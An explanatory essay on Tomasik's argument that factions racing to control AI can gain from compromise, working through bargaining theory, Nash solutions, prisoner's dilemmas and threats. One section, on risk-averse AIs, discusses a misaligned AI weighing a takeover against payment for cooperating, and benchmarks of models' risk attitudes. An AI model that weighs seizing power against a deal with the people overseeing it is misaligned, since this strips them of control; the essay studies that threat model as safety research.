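# Compromise and moral trade between value systems competing to shape AI

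## What Tomasik's essay asks and the ideas it relies on

Compromise between value systems is a topic in bargaining theory and in the ethics of the long-term future. A value system is a ranking of possible futures by how much its holder prefers them. People and groups hold value systems, and an AI could hold one too. When two groups want different things, they can fight over who decides, or they can agree on a future that gives each of them part of what it wants. Advanced AI makes this choice more important because whoever first controls a sufficiently capable system might be able to determine the future alone, with no later election or war in which the losers could recover.

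Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups racing for that kind of control can often each expect more from a settlement than from the race. Economists speak of gains from trade when an exchange leaves both parties better off, and he applied the idea to struggles for power. He wrote the essay in July 2013, the same month he helped to found the Foundational Research Institute, the think tank that later published it, and last updated it in February 2018. The institute registered its web domain on 30 August 2013, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, so the essay is slightly older than the site. On 6 March 2020 the institute announced a new name, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), because it found the old one confusing and rather grandiose for a small research group.

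Brian Tomasik studied computer science, worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine until 2013, and writes about ethics, animals and the far future from a suffering-focused perspective. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), such views give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and most of them allow that other things matter too. People with such views have an obvious reason to bargain, because many others would like to fill the future with life, knowledge or happiness and may have far more power to do it. But Tomasik addresses his argument to those other people as well. He credits much of it to Carl Shulman, whose *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) examined when a powerful AI would do better by cooperating than by attacking.

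### The ecologists and the welfarists

Tomasik opens with two factions, or groups that each act on a value system. The deep ecologists want to preserve Earth's ecosystems as they are, including all the suffering in them. The animal welfarists want to drastically reduce suffering in the wild, even if that means eliminating most wildlife habitat. They are in a winner-takes-all race to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work. The winner can impose its values on every part of the universe it will ever be able to reach, which Tomasik calls the "future light cone".

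Each faction, judging by its own values, scores complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. The two are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. This is what the race is worth to each faction beforehand, although one will end up with 100 and the other with 0.

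Suppose that the ecologists value some parts of an ecosystem more than others. They may care more about the diversity of species than the number of organisms, and more about large, majestic animals than termites. Some may mainly want the spectacle of wildlife, and might accept lifelike robots or virtual-reality simulations without the suffering. The welfarists can then offer to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, beginning with those the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on. They would keep some animals of every kind and add the robots and simulations. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would still get about 60% of what total victory would have been worth to them, and the welfarists would get about 60% too. Both sides would therefore prefer the deal, because it gives them 60% for certain instead of an expected 50%.

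The gain comes entirely from a mismatch between what one side most wants to remove and what the other most wants to keep. If the ecologists had valued every termite as much as every elephant and placed no value on the robots, removing 60% of the animals would have left them with 40 points, and they would have preferred to race. No other percentage would have worked either, because each point gained by one side would have been lost by the other, and no division of 100 points gives both sides more than 50.

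Tomasik offers the figure of 60 as a guess. How generous a settlement could be depends on what the ecologists value. He quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger, who holds that respect for nature extends to its painful killings, and an ecologist who agrees with Hettinger will not put much value on a robot antelope. Tomasik partly concedes this in a footnote, where he mentions that Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, is glad that there are real predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties". The argument would still hold if a settlement were worth only 52 to each side, provided that reaching it used up less than the two-point gain over the race.

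In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is what each side expects if they reach no agreement, here 50 for each, and neither will accept a deal that gives it less. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no side can gain without another losing. If the welfarists could spare some species the ecologists love by removing a few more insects instead, without losing anything themselves, then the first version of the deal was not on the frontier. Tomasik expects that whenever two value systems are not exact opposites, some outcomes on the frontier will be better for both than the disagreement point.

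His other example is closer to ordinary politics. A robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer consciously. Robot welfarists demand a ban. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company gives up the uses it values least, which may be most of them, and this prevents a great deal of suffering. This deal has the same structure as the one between the ecologists and the welfarists. The large difference is that it has a legislature and a committee to enforce it, which the first deal lacks.

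### Why sympathy is unnecessary and power decides the shares

Tomasik is proposing an exchange, not asking people to adopt some concern for other people's values. He has serious reservations about space colonisation, for instance, but is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will keep safeguards against future suffering. He thinks such an exchange makes sense even for a faction that cares nothing about the other side's goals or is afraid of them.

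He worked through a small case of this kind in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). Two clubs at a university fair promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi. Each thinks the other's editor does harm, so each counts a sign-up for the rival as half a sign-up lost. An hour of work on the fair as a whole brings ten new sign-ups to both clubs. An hour on a club's own booth brings fifteen to that club alone. If both clubs work on the fair, each gets 20 sign-ups while its rival also gets 20, which comes to 20 − 10 = 10. If both work on their own booths, each gets 15 − 7.5 = 7.5. So each club does better when both help with a fair that also promotes something it considers harmful, and goodwill has no part in the sum. (Each would do better still by leaving the shared work to the other, which is one reason why such deals fail.)

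Tomasik thinks that the shares in a compromise will follow each side's chance of winning an all-out fight, so the division need not be fair. That chance depends roughly on a side's money, its political, cultural and technological resources, and its room to grow. A faction with probability *p* of winning expects 100*p* points from the race and will turn down anything less. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, they expect 80 points. An agreement that gave each side 60 would leave them with 20 points less than they expect from racing, so they would race, and there is no authority above the factions to stop them.

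Tomasik calls this "might makes right" and admits that we may not like it. The phrase claims too much if taken literally, because his argument is about which agreements rivals would accept, and they can accept an unjust one. The same effect appears throughout bargaining theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) calls it threat advantage, meaning that the party that loses less if talks fail can press for better terms. John Rawls denied that dividing things by threat advantage could count as a conception of justice.

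The factions' unequal shares are uncomfortable, but so is the position of the wild animals, which have no money or votes and affect the settlement only through whatever power the welfarists happen to have. The settlement will therefore not give every animal equal weight, even if the welfarists do. If the welfarists' chance of winning were 10%, an agreement could leave most suffering in the wild untouched and still be better for them than the race. This is also the best defence of power-weighted shares, since the weak side's alternative is a 90% chance of getting nothing and no fairer deal is available.

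The defence takes the odds as given, but Tomasik does not think factions should. He compares them to the founders of a start-up deciding whether to sell. Google offered $5.75 billion for the discount-coupon company Groupon in 2010. Groupon refused, and by 2012 the market valued it at less than that. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early for too little. Every faction that expects to grow has the same reason to wait, but their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%, so some of their expectations must be wrong. Basing each faction's share of a compromise on its power also gives every faction a reason to gain power before the talks begin.

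### Values, facts and persuasion

Tomasik limits the argument to conflicts of value because he thinks conflicts of fact have a different remedy, since evidence and argument could in principle end them. Suppose Alice believes there are about 180 countries in the world and Bob believes there are about 210. Each can treat the other's belief as evidence, and both become more accurate if they meet at 195, the number of independent states that the US State Department recognises. But the ecologists' desire to keep the insects is not evidence that the welfarists should want to keep them, so two factions that understand each other perfectly may still want incompatible futures. Tomasik therefore expects value conflicts to be the deeper problem in the long run, once the agents involved are rational enough to learn from one another's beliefs.

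Tomasik acknowledges that disagreements about facts and values are harder to separate in practice. Disputes over gun control or climate policy are nominally about facts, but people fight them as if they were about values. Even Alice and Bob can go wrong if only one of them changes their estimate. If Bob moves to 195 while Alice stays at 180, and their joint decisions average the two views, they will act on 187.5, which is further from the truth than if Bob had also refused to move.

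People who think some moral views are correct can raise a deeper objection, that argument could settle part of what Tomasik would settle by bargaining. He treats values as things that people want, which leaves the factions no correct view to discover. Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* allows that people might converge on the right moral view, or converge partway and trade over what remains.

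Moral persuasion falls somewhere between the two kinds of conflict, because it uses arguments and evidence to change what people want. Six weeks before Tomasik wrote his essay, Paul Christiano argued in *Against moral advocacy* (2013) that changing society's long-term values is probably not a reasonable goal for an altruist, chiefly because success would not be especially desirable. Tomasik lists Christiano's writings among his influences, but his own view is more mixed and depends on how the listener regards the method.

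An activist who campaigns against the death penalty takes supporters from the opposing camp, but if she wins them over with facts and sound reasoning, she also leaves them better informed. Most people welcome that, as students in a seminar welcome each other's comments. Smear tactics and ominous music instead bypass people's judgement. Tomasik borrows a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, and Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone killed. Using such tactics on someone is like secretly giving him the pill. Two opposed lobby groups that persuade this way would both gain by cancelling some of their spending and giving the money to a cause they share, while two groups that improve the public debate may do better to carry on.

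The test gives the listener a good deal of authority, and Tomasik considers an unpleasant consequence of this. His Farmer Joe believes that Black Americans should be slaves and does not want his mind changed, by good arguments or bad ones. Under the test, persuading Joe technically harms him. Tomasik answers that a compromise weighted by power would still come out more than 99% against slavery, and that opponents of slavery could perhaps buy Joe's consent to be persuaded with a couple of shirts. The first answer works only because opponents of slavery now hold nearly all the power. In a society that slaveholders controlled, the same weighting would have given abolitionists very little, and enslaved people even less.

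In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Tobias Baumann distinguishes advocacy that helps people towards the views they would hold on reflection from advocacy that merely promotes the speaker's values. He thinks only the second is a problem for cooperation. This distinction removes Joe's veto, although somebody still has to judge which kind of advocacy is going on. But it doesn't solve a problem that power-weighted shares create. Converts make a faction stronger, and its strength sets its disagreement point, so even the fairest argument, if it succeeds, improves one side's terms at another's expense, however much it helps the person who hears it.

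All of this assumes that a worthwhile bargain exists, and the opening story mostly stipulates that one does. How far above 50 real factions could get depends on how much their goals conflict and how willing they are to gamble for everything. The story also doesn't specify how the gains are divided. Equal odds make 60 for each look natural, but 51 for one side and 68 for the other would also leave both better off than racing. It is also unclear what would make the factions keep a deal. Tomasik grants that markets and contracts rest on legal enforcement, and that a faction in sole control of the future would face no opposition if it decided to keep everything.

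## Where the gains come from and how they would be shared

In the story of the ecologists and the welfarists, both sides gain because each gives up what it values least. Tomasik describes two other sources of gain. Factions may need different resources, and some would rather have a guaranteed share of the future than gamble on getting all of it. Some pairs of rivals have only one of these reasons to compromise, and some have none.

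### Planets, stars and pollution

Tomasik imagines a race between a faction that wants to fill the universe with happy minds and one that wants to fill it with paperclips, the stock example in AI safety of a pointless goal. The paperclip faction needs planets for the iron and carbon to make steel, while the other needs stars for the energy to run simulated minds. If both are risk-neutral, they value a 50% chance of everything exactly as much as half of everything. With even odds of winning, each can therefore be treated as already owning half the planets and half the stars, and the two can trade planets for stars.

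In a made-up example, the paperclip makers value all the planets at 80 points and all the stars at 20, while their rivals value the planets at 20 and the stars at 80. If they split each resource equally, each faction gets 50 points. If the paperclip makers take all the planets and their rivals take all the stars, each gets 80. The size of the gain depends on how much the factions' preferred resources differ. Most of the solar system's iron is in the Sun, so if people learned to mine stars, both factions might want the same resource.

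The analogy with markets also covers side effects. Many factions may want to run learning programs that happen to suffer, and a faction devoted to reducing suffering would object to this much as a town's residents object to a factory's smoke. It could offer the others stars and planets that it would otherwise have had some chance of controlling, in exchange for their using programs that don't suffer but need slightly more resources. This may be the most important kind of trade for suffering reducers, since much of what they want depends on how others use their resources.

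### The value of certainty

A faction is risk-averse in resources if each extra unit is worth less to it than the one before. Tomasik's clearest case is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten for backup. Her chance of winning the whole universe is negligible, but a settlement could give her what she wants while taking almost nothing from anyone else. The settlement's value to her is therefore roughly the probability that it goes through. People who mainly want humanity to survive are in a similar position, because keeping the Earth's present population alive would take very little of the universe's resources.

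This is how insurance works. A homeowner pays more than her expected loss to be rid of the risk, and the insurer makes a profit because losing one house matters little to it. Only one of them has to dislike risk for both to gain. Tomasik imagines egoists bargaining as a group, as employees do in a group insurance plan, with the more powerful ones able to get better coverage.

He also lists negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, among the factions that might be risk-averse, because they need only some computing power to study the problem and don't want to fill the cosmos with anything. This is doubtful, because a negative utilitarian who has finished her research still cares about every star where another faction runs programs that suffer, and the millionth such star matters to her as much as the first. Her values look linear in the amount of suffering other factions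 would cause, meaning that twice as much is always twice as bad.

### Where the gains vanish

Suppose two factions want the same resource for incompatible purposes, have equal chances of winning, and would waste nothing by racing. Whether both can gain by dividing it depends on the smallest guaranteed share each would accept in place of a 50% chance of all of it.

| How value grows with the share | Value of half, out of 100 | Smallest acceptable share |
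|---|---|---|
| As its square root (risk-averse) | 70.7 | 25% |
| In proportion (linear) | 50 | 50% |
| As its square (increasing returns) | 25 | 70.7% |

Both factions can gain from a deal if the smallest shares they would accept add up to less than 100%. A risk-averse faction and a linear one need only 75% between them, which leaves a quarter of the resource to bargain over. Two linear factions need exactly 100%, so they gain nothing from certainty. Tomasik concedes this in a footnote about a paperclip maximiser with twice the power of a staple maximiser. If neither values the other's product, both are indifferent between a guaranteed split of two-thirds to one-third and a race with the same odds. They could still avoid the losses from a race, but that is a much weaker reason to settle than the one in the opening story.

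A faction with increasing returns can be worse off with a settlement than with a gamble on winning everything. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. He thinks such agents are rare. If *M* is all the matter in reach, half of it makes a brain worth (*M*/2)² = *M*²/4, while a 50% chance of all of it is worth *M*²/2, twice as much. This agent and a linear rival can't agree on a division, because the smallest shares they would accept add up to 120.7% of the matter. With a risk-averse rival the total is 95.7%, so a narrow deal is possible. Two factions with increasing returns would do better to toss a coin for everything than to divide it, provided the loser would accept the result.

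### AIs that would rather be paid

If risk aversion makes deals possible, AI developers could try to make their systems risk-averse. The philosopher William MacAskill suggested this in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview posted by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on 22 April 2026. He considered a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, with perhaps a 50% chance of taking over the world. If the AI values resources linearly, and the world economy is worth about a quadrillion dollars, people would have to offer it $500 trillion to make cooperation as attractive as a takeover. A sufficiently risk-averse AI would settle for far less. MacAskill thinks risk aversion is a large part of why rebellions are rare in rich democracies, where most people have a good deal to lose.

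He allowed two exceptions for linear AIs. An AI with only a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of success might accept a modest sum. An AI might also accept one if it is unsure what it would value after reflection and expects its values either to converge with human values or to leave room for very large gains from trade.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) gives a numerical example of the proposal. The AI in the example values wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises quickly at first but never exceeds 1. A 50% chance of the whole universe is therefore worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. A promise of $394 is then worth 0.51 × 0.98, just over 0.5, so the AI cooperates. If the AI is 10,000 times less risk-averse, the promise needed rises to $3.94 million, which is still tiny compared with half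 the universe.

The deal works only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that is almost certain of winning will rebel, so the proposal is mainly about earlier systems. The price is also low because one party chooses the other's preferences in advance, whereas Tomasik's factions already have their own values. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may matter morally.

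It is uncertain whether real systems would have such preferences. MacAskill said that language models seem somewhat risk-averse after their initial training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) found that newer models are closer to risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 would accept about 7.6 tokens for certain instead of an even chance of 20 or nothing, while GPT-5.6 required about 9.5, which counts as neutral on the paper's scale. The frontier models were more cautious when the stakes were larger. Offered an even chance of $5 or $15, Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payout for certainty. When the amounts were $5 million and $15 million, it would give up about 15%. Even the less risk-averse of Thornley and MacAskill's two AIs would give up about 43% at the higher stakes. The models' choices were hypothetical, and nobody knows how well they predict what a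 model would do with a real chance of power.

Developers can use only small gambles to train models to be more cautious, but the gamble that matters is enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures how well this caution carries over to larger gambles. According to Thornley and MacAskill, it carries over substantially but imperfectly. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports training four models to behave as if they always had a description of a risk-averse character in context. The two Gemma models learned the character well, and the two Qwen models much less so. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

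MacAskill himself raised another worry. As AIs learn, reflect and compete, those that value resources linearly might accumulate the most power, and they would be the hardest to win over by offering them resources.

### Calculating a division

When several deals would benefit both sides, they still have to choose one. The usual starting point is the Nash bargaining solution, which Nash (1950) proposed in *The Bargaining Problem*. It is the available agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

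Nash illustrated the rule with two men who barter. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, worth 8 to him and 9 to Jack. Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife, worth 4 to him and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60, and no other swap of their goods gives a higher one. If all of Jack's numbers were multiplied by ten, the product would grow tenfold for every possible swap, and the same swap would still have the highest. Applying the rule therefore never requires comparing a point of Bill's with a point of Jack's. This is useful for value systems, because nobody knows how to weigh an ecologist's satisfaction against a welfarist's.

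Tomasik applies the rule to an illustrative Pareto frontier. If the welfarists get *x* points, the most the ecologists can get is

*y* = 100 − *x*²/100.

Either side can get 100 if the other gets nothing. Between those extremes, the curve lies above the straight line of possible races. For example, when the welfarists get 50, the ecologists can get 75. Dividing a single resource between the two sides gives exactly this curve if the ecologists value their share in proportion to its size and the welfarists value theirs in proportion to its square root.

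Let the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning and the ecologists 80%. The disagreement point is then (20, 80), and the task is to maximise (*x* − 20)(*y* − 80). Substituting the frontier for *y* gives

(*x* − 20)(20 − *x*²/100).

At the maximum the slope of this expression is zero:

20 + 0.4*x* − 0.03*x*² = 0.

The positive solution is *x* = 33.3, where the frontier gives *y* = 88.9. The welfarists gain 13.3 points over the race and the ecologists gain 8.9, so the product of their gains is 118.5. Tomasik used a table that raises *x* in steps of two points. In it, the product is 117.12 at *x* = 32 and reaches its highest value, 118.16, at *x* = 34 and *y* = 88.44. He reports the compromise as about (34, 88).

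With even chances the expression becomes (*x* − 50)(50 − *x*²/100), and its slope is zero when 50 + *x* − 0.03*x*² = 0. This gives about 60.8 for the welfarists and 63.1 for the ecologists, and the expression equals 140.8. An equal division on this frontier would give each side 61.8 and a slightly lower value, 139.3. The opening story's deal of 60 each lies just inside the frontier, since the ecologists could have had 64 with the welfarists still at 60.

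If the welfarists really value their share of the resource by its square root, 60.8 points correspond to only 37% of it, although they had an even chance of winning it all. When their chance is 20%, they get 11%. They are still better off than in the race, but Tomasik's rule of thumb that shares follow the chances of winning fails here if "shares" means stars and planets. A faction that badly wants to avoid ending up with nothing has to accept worse terms than an equally strong rival that doesn't mind the gamble, and the $394 AI is an extreme case of this.

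### Bargaining leverage

Tomasik considers a simpler way to divide resources, in which each faction is represented by an arrow that points towards what it wants and has a length equal to its power, and the arrows are added together. If a paperclip faction is twice as strong as a staple faction, two-thirds of the resources go to paperclips and one-third to staples.

Then he supposes that someone invents a staple that can hold paperclips, and that no paperclip can hold staples. The staple makers wouldn't fill their staples by default, but they can now offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources, even though the odds of winning the race haven't changed.

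Suppose that every 100 units of resources spent on staples can also yield 50 units' worth of paperclips. The paperclip makers expect 66.7 units from the race. They would get the same from an agreement that gave two-thirds of the resources to staples, because they would get 33.3 units from their own share and 33.3 from the staples. Any staple share between one-third and two-thirds therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as the race. The paperclip makers take the whole gain at the bottom of that range, and the staple makers take it at the top. The Nash solution is in the middle, with half the resources going to each side, even though the paperclip makers are twice as strong.

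### What the Nash solution assumes

Nash derived his rule from conditions he thought a reasonable bargain would meet. The two sides should not pass up an agreement that is better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If some options disappear but the agreement they would have chosen remains, they should still choose it.

The last condition is the easiest to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On Tomasik's frontier with 20–80 odds, this comes to about (33.5, 88.8), almost the same as Nash's (33.3, 88.9). If a law then ruled out every agreement worth more than 89 to the ecologists, Nash's answer would still be available and wouldn't change. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's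 rule, the ecologists' largest possible gain would shrink, so their share would shrink too, and the division would move to about (37.1, 86.2). The ecologists would argue for Nash's rule and the welfarists for the alternative, and neither would be making a logical error.

Nash also assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Real factions have good reasons to hide what they would settle for. He considered only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent, but the winner of a race for advanced AI affects the loser's well-being without the loser's consent. Tomasik allows for this by including the odds of the race in the disagreement point. A faction might then try to improve its terms by making disagreement worse for the other side, and such threats need separate treatment.

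A faction can also reject the product rule and still be acting rationally. Tomasik points out that every division in his table is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. If the ecologists insist on 84, the welfarists' best reply is to ask for 40, and if the ecologists insist on 92, it is to ask for about 28.

### Three or more factions

With more than two factions, an agreement can be better for everyone than the race and still fall apart, because some factions may do better by leaving together. Suppose three equally strong factions are dividing 100 points, which they can transfer to one another without loss, and any two could be sure of beating the third. An equal division gives each faction 33.3. Two can break away and take 50 each. The third can then offer one of them 60 to switch partners and keep 40 for itself. No division is stable,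 because some pair always has less than 100 points between them and could take all 100 by breaking away.

One rule for such cases is the Shapley value, which gives each faction the average of what it adds to the group across every order in which the factions could join. Here each faction gets 33.3, which is fair in an obvious sense but doesn't stop two factions from leaving. Tomasik notes that the Shapley division is stable when a newcomer always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, but he doubts that this will always hold in practice.

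The example also assumed that factions could transfer points freely. On a curved frontier like Tomasik's, one point given up by the welfarists may bring the ecologists more or less than one point. Game theorists have several rival rules for dividing the gains in this harder case. In *A Comparison of Non-Transferable Utility Values*, Hart (2004) used a simple example to compare three of them, proposed by John Harsanyi, by Lloyd Shapley, and by Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen. The three rules rest on different axioms and can divide the same gains differently. Tomasik guesses that one of them might eventually become a Schelling point, a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to, though factions that would lose by it would have reason to propose another.

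## Why rivals may fail to agree, and what could make a deal hold

Two factions may race even when a bargain would be better for both. Tomasik compares them to two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows. The seals could take 50 cows each and avoid injury, but they fight. States do the same, and Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why two states that know a war will damage them both don't agree beforehand to the outcome they expect from it.

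In his example, two sides dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a fight, and fighting costs each of them $20. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each side, and both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. The cost of fighting creates room for a deal even when every dollar one side gains is a dollar the other loses. For two linear factions that want the same resource, avoiding a fight may be the only gain from a deal.

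Fearon gave three reasons why rational rivals might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have secrets and a motive to bluff, they may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement, or the prize may be hard to divide. He found the third reason much less convincing than the other two.

### Bluffing and overconfidence

If both sides in the $100 dispute are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division can satisfy both. Talks can fail even when the sides are much less confident, because each wants more than half once it puts its own chance of winning above 70%.

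The same thing can happen on the frontier *y* = 100 − *x*²/100. Suppose the welfarists and the ecologists both put their own chance of winning at *p*. The welfarists demand at least 100*p* points, which leaves at most 100 − 100*p*² for the ecologists, who also demand 100*p*. A deal is possible only if

*p*² + *p* ≤ 1,

which holds up to *p* = 0.618. If both sides put their chances at 60%, the welfarists can have 60 points and the ecologists 64. If both say 65%, giving the welfarists their 65 points leaves the ecologists with 57.75, so they race. The gains from trade therefore double as a margin for error, because the two estimates can add up to almost 124% before the deal is lost.

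Rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so Fearon traced these disagreements to private information. The sides could share what they know, but a weak side has an incentive to claim that it is strong, so nobody believes a strong side that says the same. Proving strength can also reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of the quality of its forces just by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI developer with a secret lead would face a similar problem, since the most convincing way to prove that it has a new method is to reveal the method.

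Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Standard models of bluffing can't easily explain this, because in those models a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to make enough concessions to avoid war.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

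Powell's own explanation was that states can't bind themselves to the agreements they would prefer. The ecologists and the welfarists face a severe version of this problem. Suppose each side gets 60 points if both honour their deal and 50 if both race. If only one side honours the deal, the other gets everything.

| | Ecologists honour the deal | Ecologists break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Welfarists honour the deal** | 60 each | Welfarists 0, ecologists 100 |
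| **Welfarists break it** | Welfarists 100, ecologists 0 | 50 each |

If the ecologists honour the deal, the welfarists get 100 by breaking it and 60 by keeping it. If the ecologists break it, the welfarists get 50 by breaking it too and nothing by keeping it. Breaking the deal is better in both cases, and the ecologists can reason the same way, so both sides break it and end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Tomasik describes the race for the first artificial general intelligence as one the factions play only once.

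Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the factions face this choice repeatedly, with a probability *d* of another round after each one, and that they race in every later round after a single betrayal. Keeping the deal is then worth 60/(1 − *d*) in total. Breaking it brings 100 once and 50 in every later round, or 100 + 50*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping it is at least as good if *d* is 0.8 or more. Tomasik notes that an AI race has many intermediate steps at which the parties can cooperate or not. He advises suffering reducers to help other value systems first and to withdraw that help temporarily if the others don't reciprocate, much as the successful strategies did in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments.

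The calculation assumes that the victim can retaliate. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future meetings doesn't restrain them, because a dead man can't retaliate. Likewise, a faction that gains sole control of AI by breaking the deal gets 100 points in every later round, which is better than 60 however long the future lasts. Fear of that betrayal can also undermine earlier cooperation, since neither side wants to help a rival gain sole control first.

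A change in relative strength can make an agreement impossible even before anyone wins. Suppose the odds are even today, but everyone expects the ecologists' chance of winning to reach 90% next year. If the two sides then divided the gains by Nash's rule, the welfarists would get about 22 points, so they would rather race now for an expected 50. The ecologists would gladly promise to keep a deal that gives each side 60 points, but nothing would stop them from reopening it once they were stronger. Fearon explains preventive war similarly, arguing that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Powell found that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war, which is a bad sign for factions competing over AI, since it advances month by month.

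Rivals for an indivisible prize also face the problem of making a deal hold. Two princes can't both sit on the Spanish throne, but their backers could in principle alternate them or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. Powell argued that because fighting harms both sides, some agreement is always better for both, even when they can't divide the prize, and that the obstacle is getting them to abide by it. If rivals drew lots for control of the future, the loser would have an enormous incentive to demand another draw.

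### Settling early and sharing power

Tomasik's main remedy is to reach a deal before anyone launches self-replicating space probes, while the factions are close enough to bargain quickly and watch each other. They could divide the universe among themselves or agree on a shared "payload" of values for every probe to carry. With a shared payload, no faction would gain by colonising more than its share, because its probes would spread the same compromise everywhere.

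Bargaining would be far slower once the factions had spread across space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, is about 110 million light-years across. If its factions sent digital representatives to a congress at the centre, the most distant ones would travel for 55 million years each way. Tomasik calculates that they could hold about 10,000 rounds of talks over a trillion years, though he admits that this ignores the expansion of space. A congress for the Milky Way would need only about 100,000 years per round.

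Verification is even harder. Tomasik doubts that anyone could reliably check whether a distant galaxy was keeping its promises, since it could destroy any inspectors the congress sent. He therefore suggests that every galaxy should have a mixed population in which each faction is strong enough to restrain the others. This local balance of power would be more dependable than a promise from millions of light-years away. But one faction might still wipe out another in a local war, and the rest of the supercluster might never learn of it or be able to put it right.

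Any permanent settlement also depends on the factions' descendants keeping the same goals for billions of years while they learn and change. Tomasik thinks this would be very hard to achieve in complex AI systems. Descendants in galaxies that had lost contact with each other might develop different values and eventually fight.

These proposals mostly apply after a deal has held on Earth. A shared payload doesn't help if the faction that builds the AI can secretly load its own values instead. Tomasik's more immediate remedies (moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance) do address the prisoner's dilemma. If a world government could reliably take more than 40 of a deal-breaker's 100 points, each side would do better to honour the deal as long as the other did. The government would have to act before the deal-breaker's AI became too powerful to punish.

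Tomasik tried to estimate the value of such work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014). He imagined two superpowers racing to build AI, one of which would allow 2% more suffering than the other. If each were equally likely to win, the expected suffering would be 1.01 times that under the more humane power. He supposed that a compromise could lower this to 1.009, a reduction of about 0.1%.

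He then multiplied this by a chain of deliberately low probabilities, including a 20% chance that people develop strong AI within a few centuries, a 5% chance that it embodies human values, and a 10% chance that ten billion person-years of work could turn the race into a compromise. He also allowed a 35% chance that such work would do as much harm as the good he hoped for, so he multiplied by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. On this estimate, one person's year of work would reduce future suffering by a fraction of 6 × 10⁻²¹. Tomasik put the future suffering that people today can influence at 10²⁵ years, after heavy discounts, so a year of work would prevent 60,000 expected years of suffering.

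Tomasik warned against comparing this with ordinary estimates of charities' impact, because his inputs were "noisy and arbitrary" and covered only one of many possible futures. Changing a single discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ would raise the result to six billion years. The allowance for backfiring matters even more, since it can turn the estimated benefit into harm. If the chance of doing harm were 45%, the result would fall to 20,000 years, and at 55% the work would cause 20,000 years of suffering. The estimate is therefore not a true lower bound. He put more weight on the general idea that cooperation leaves later generations better able to deal with unforeseen problems.

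### Threats

Some ways of bargaining, such as making threats, could make the future worse than if the parties had never met. A threat is a commitment to make things worse by another party's values unless that party concedes something. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. The threat lowers his disagreement point, so he may accept terms he would otherwise have refused.

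Forethought argues that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value. This follows if bad things count for much more than good ones, as they do on suffering-focused views, or if they take far fewer resources to produce. Suppose a faction values resources linearly and gains ten points from a compromise, as in the opening story. If carried-out threats used 1% of all resources, and each unit did ten times as much harm by the faction's values as a well-used unit does good, the harm would cancel the gain. People with better values might also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

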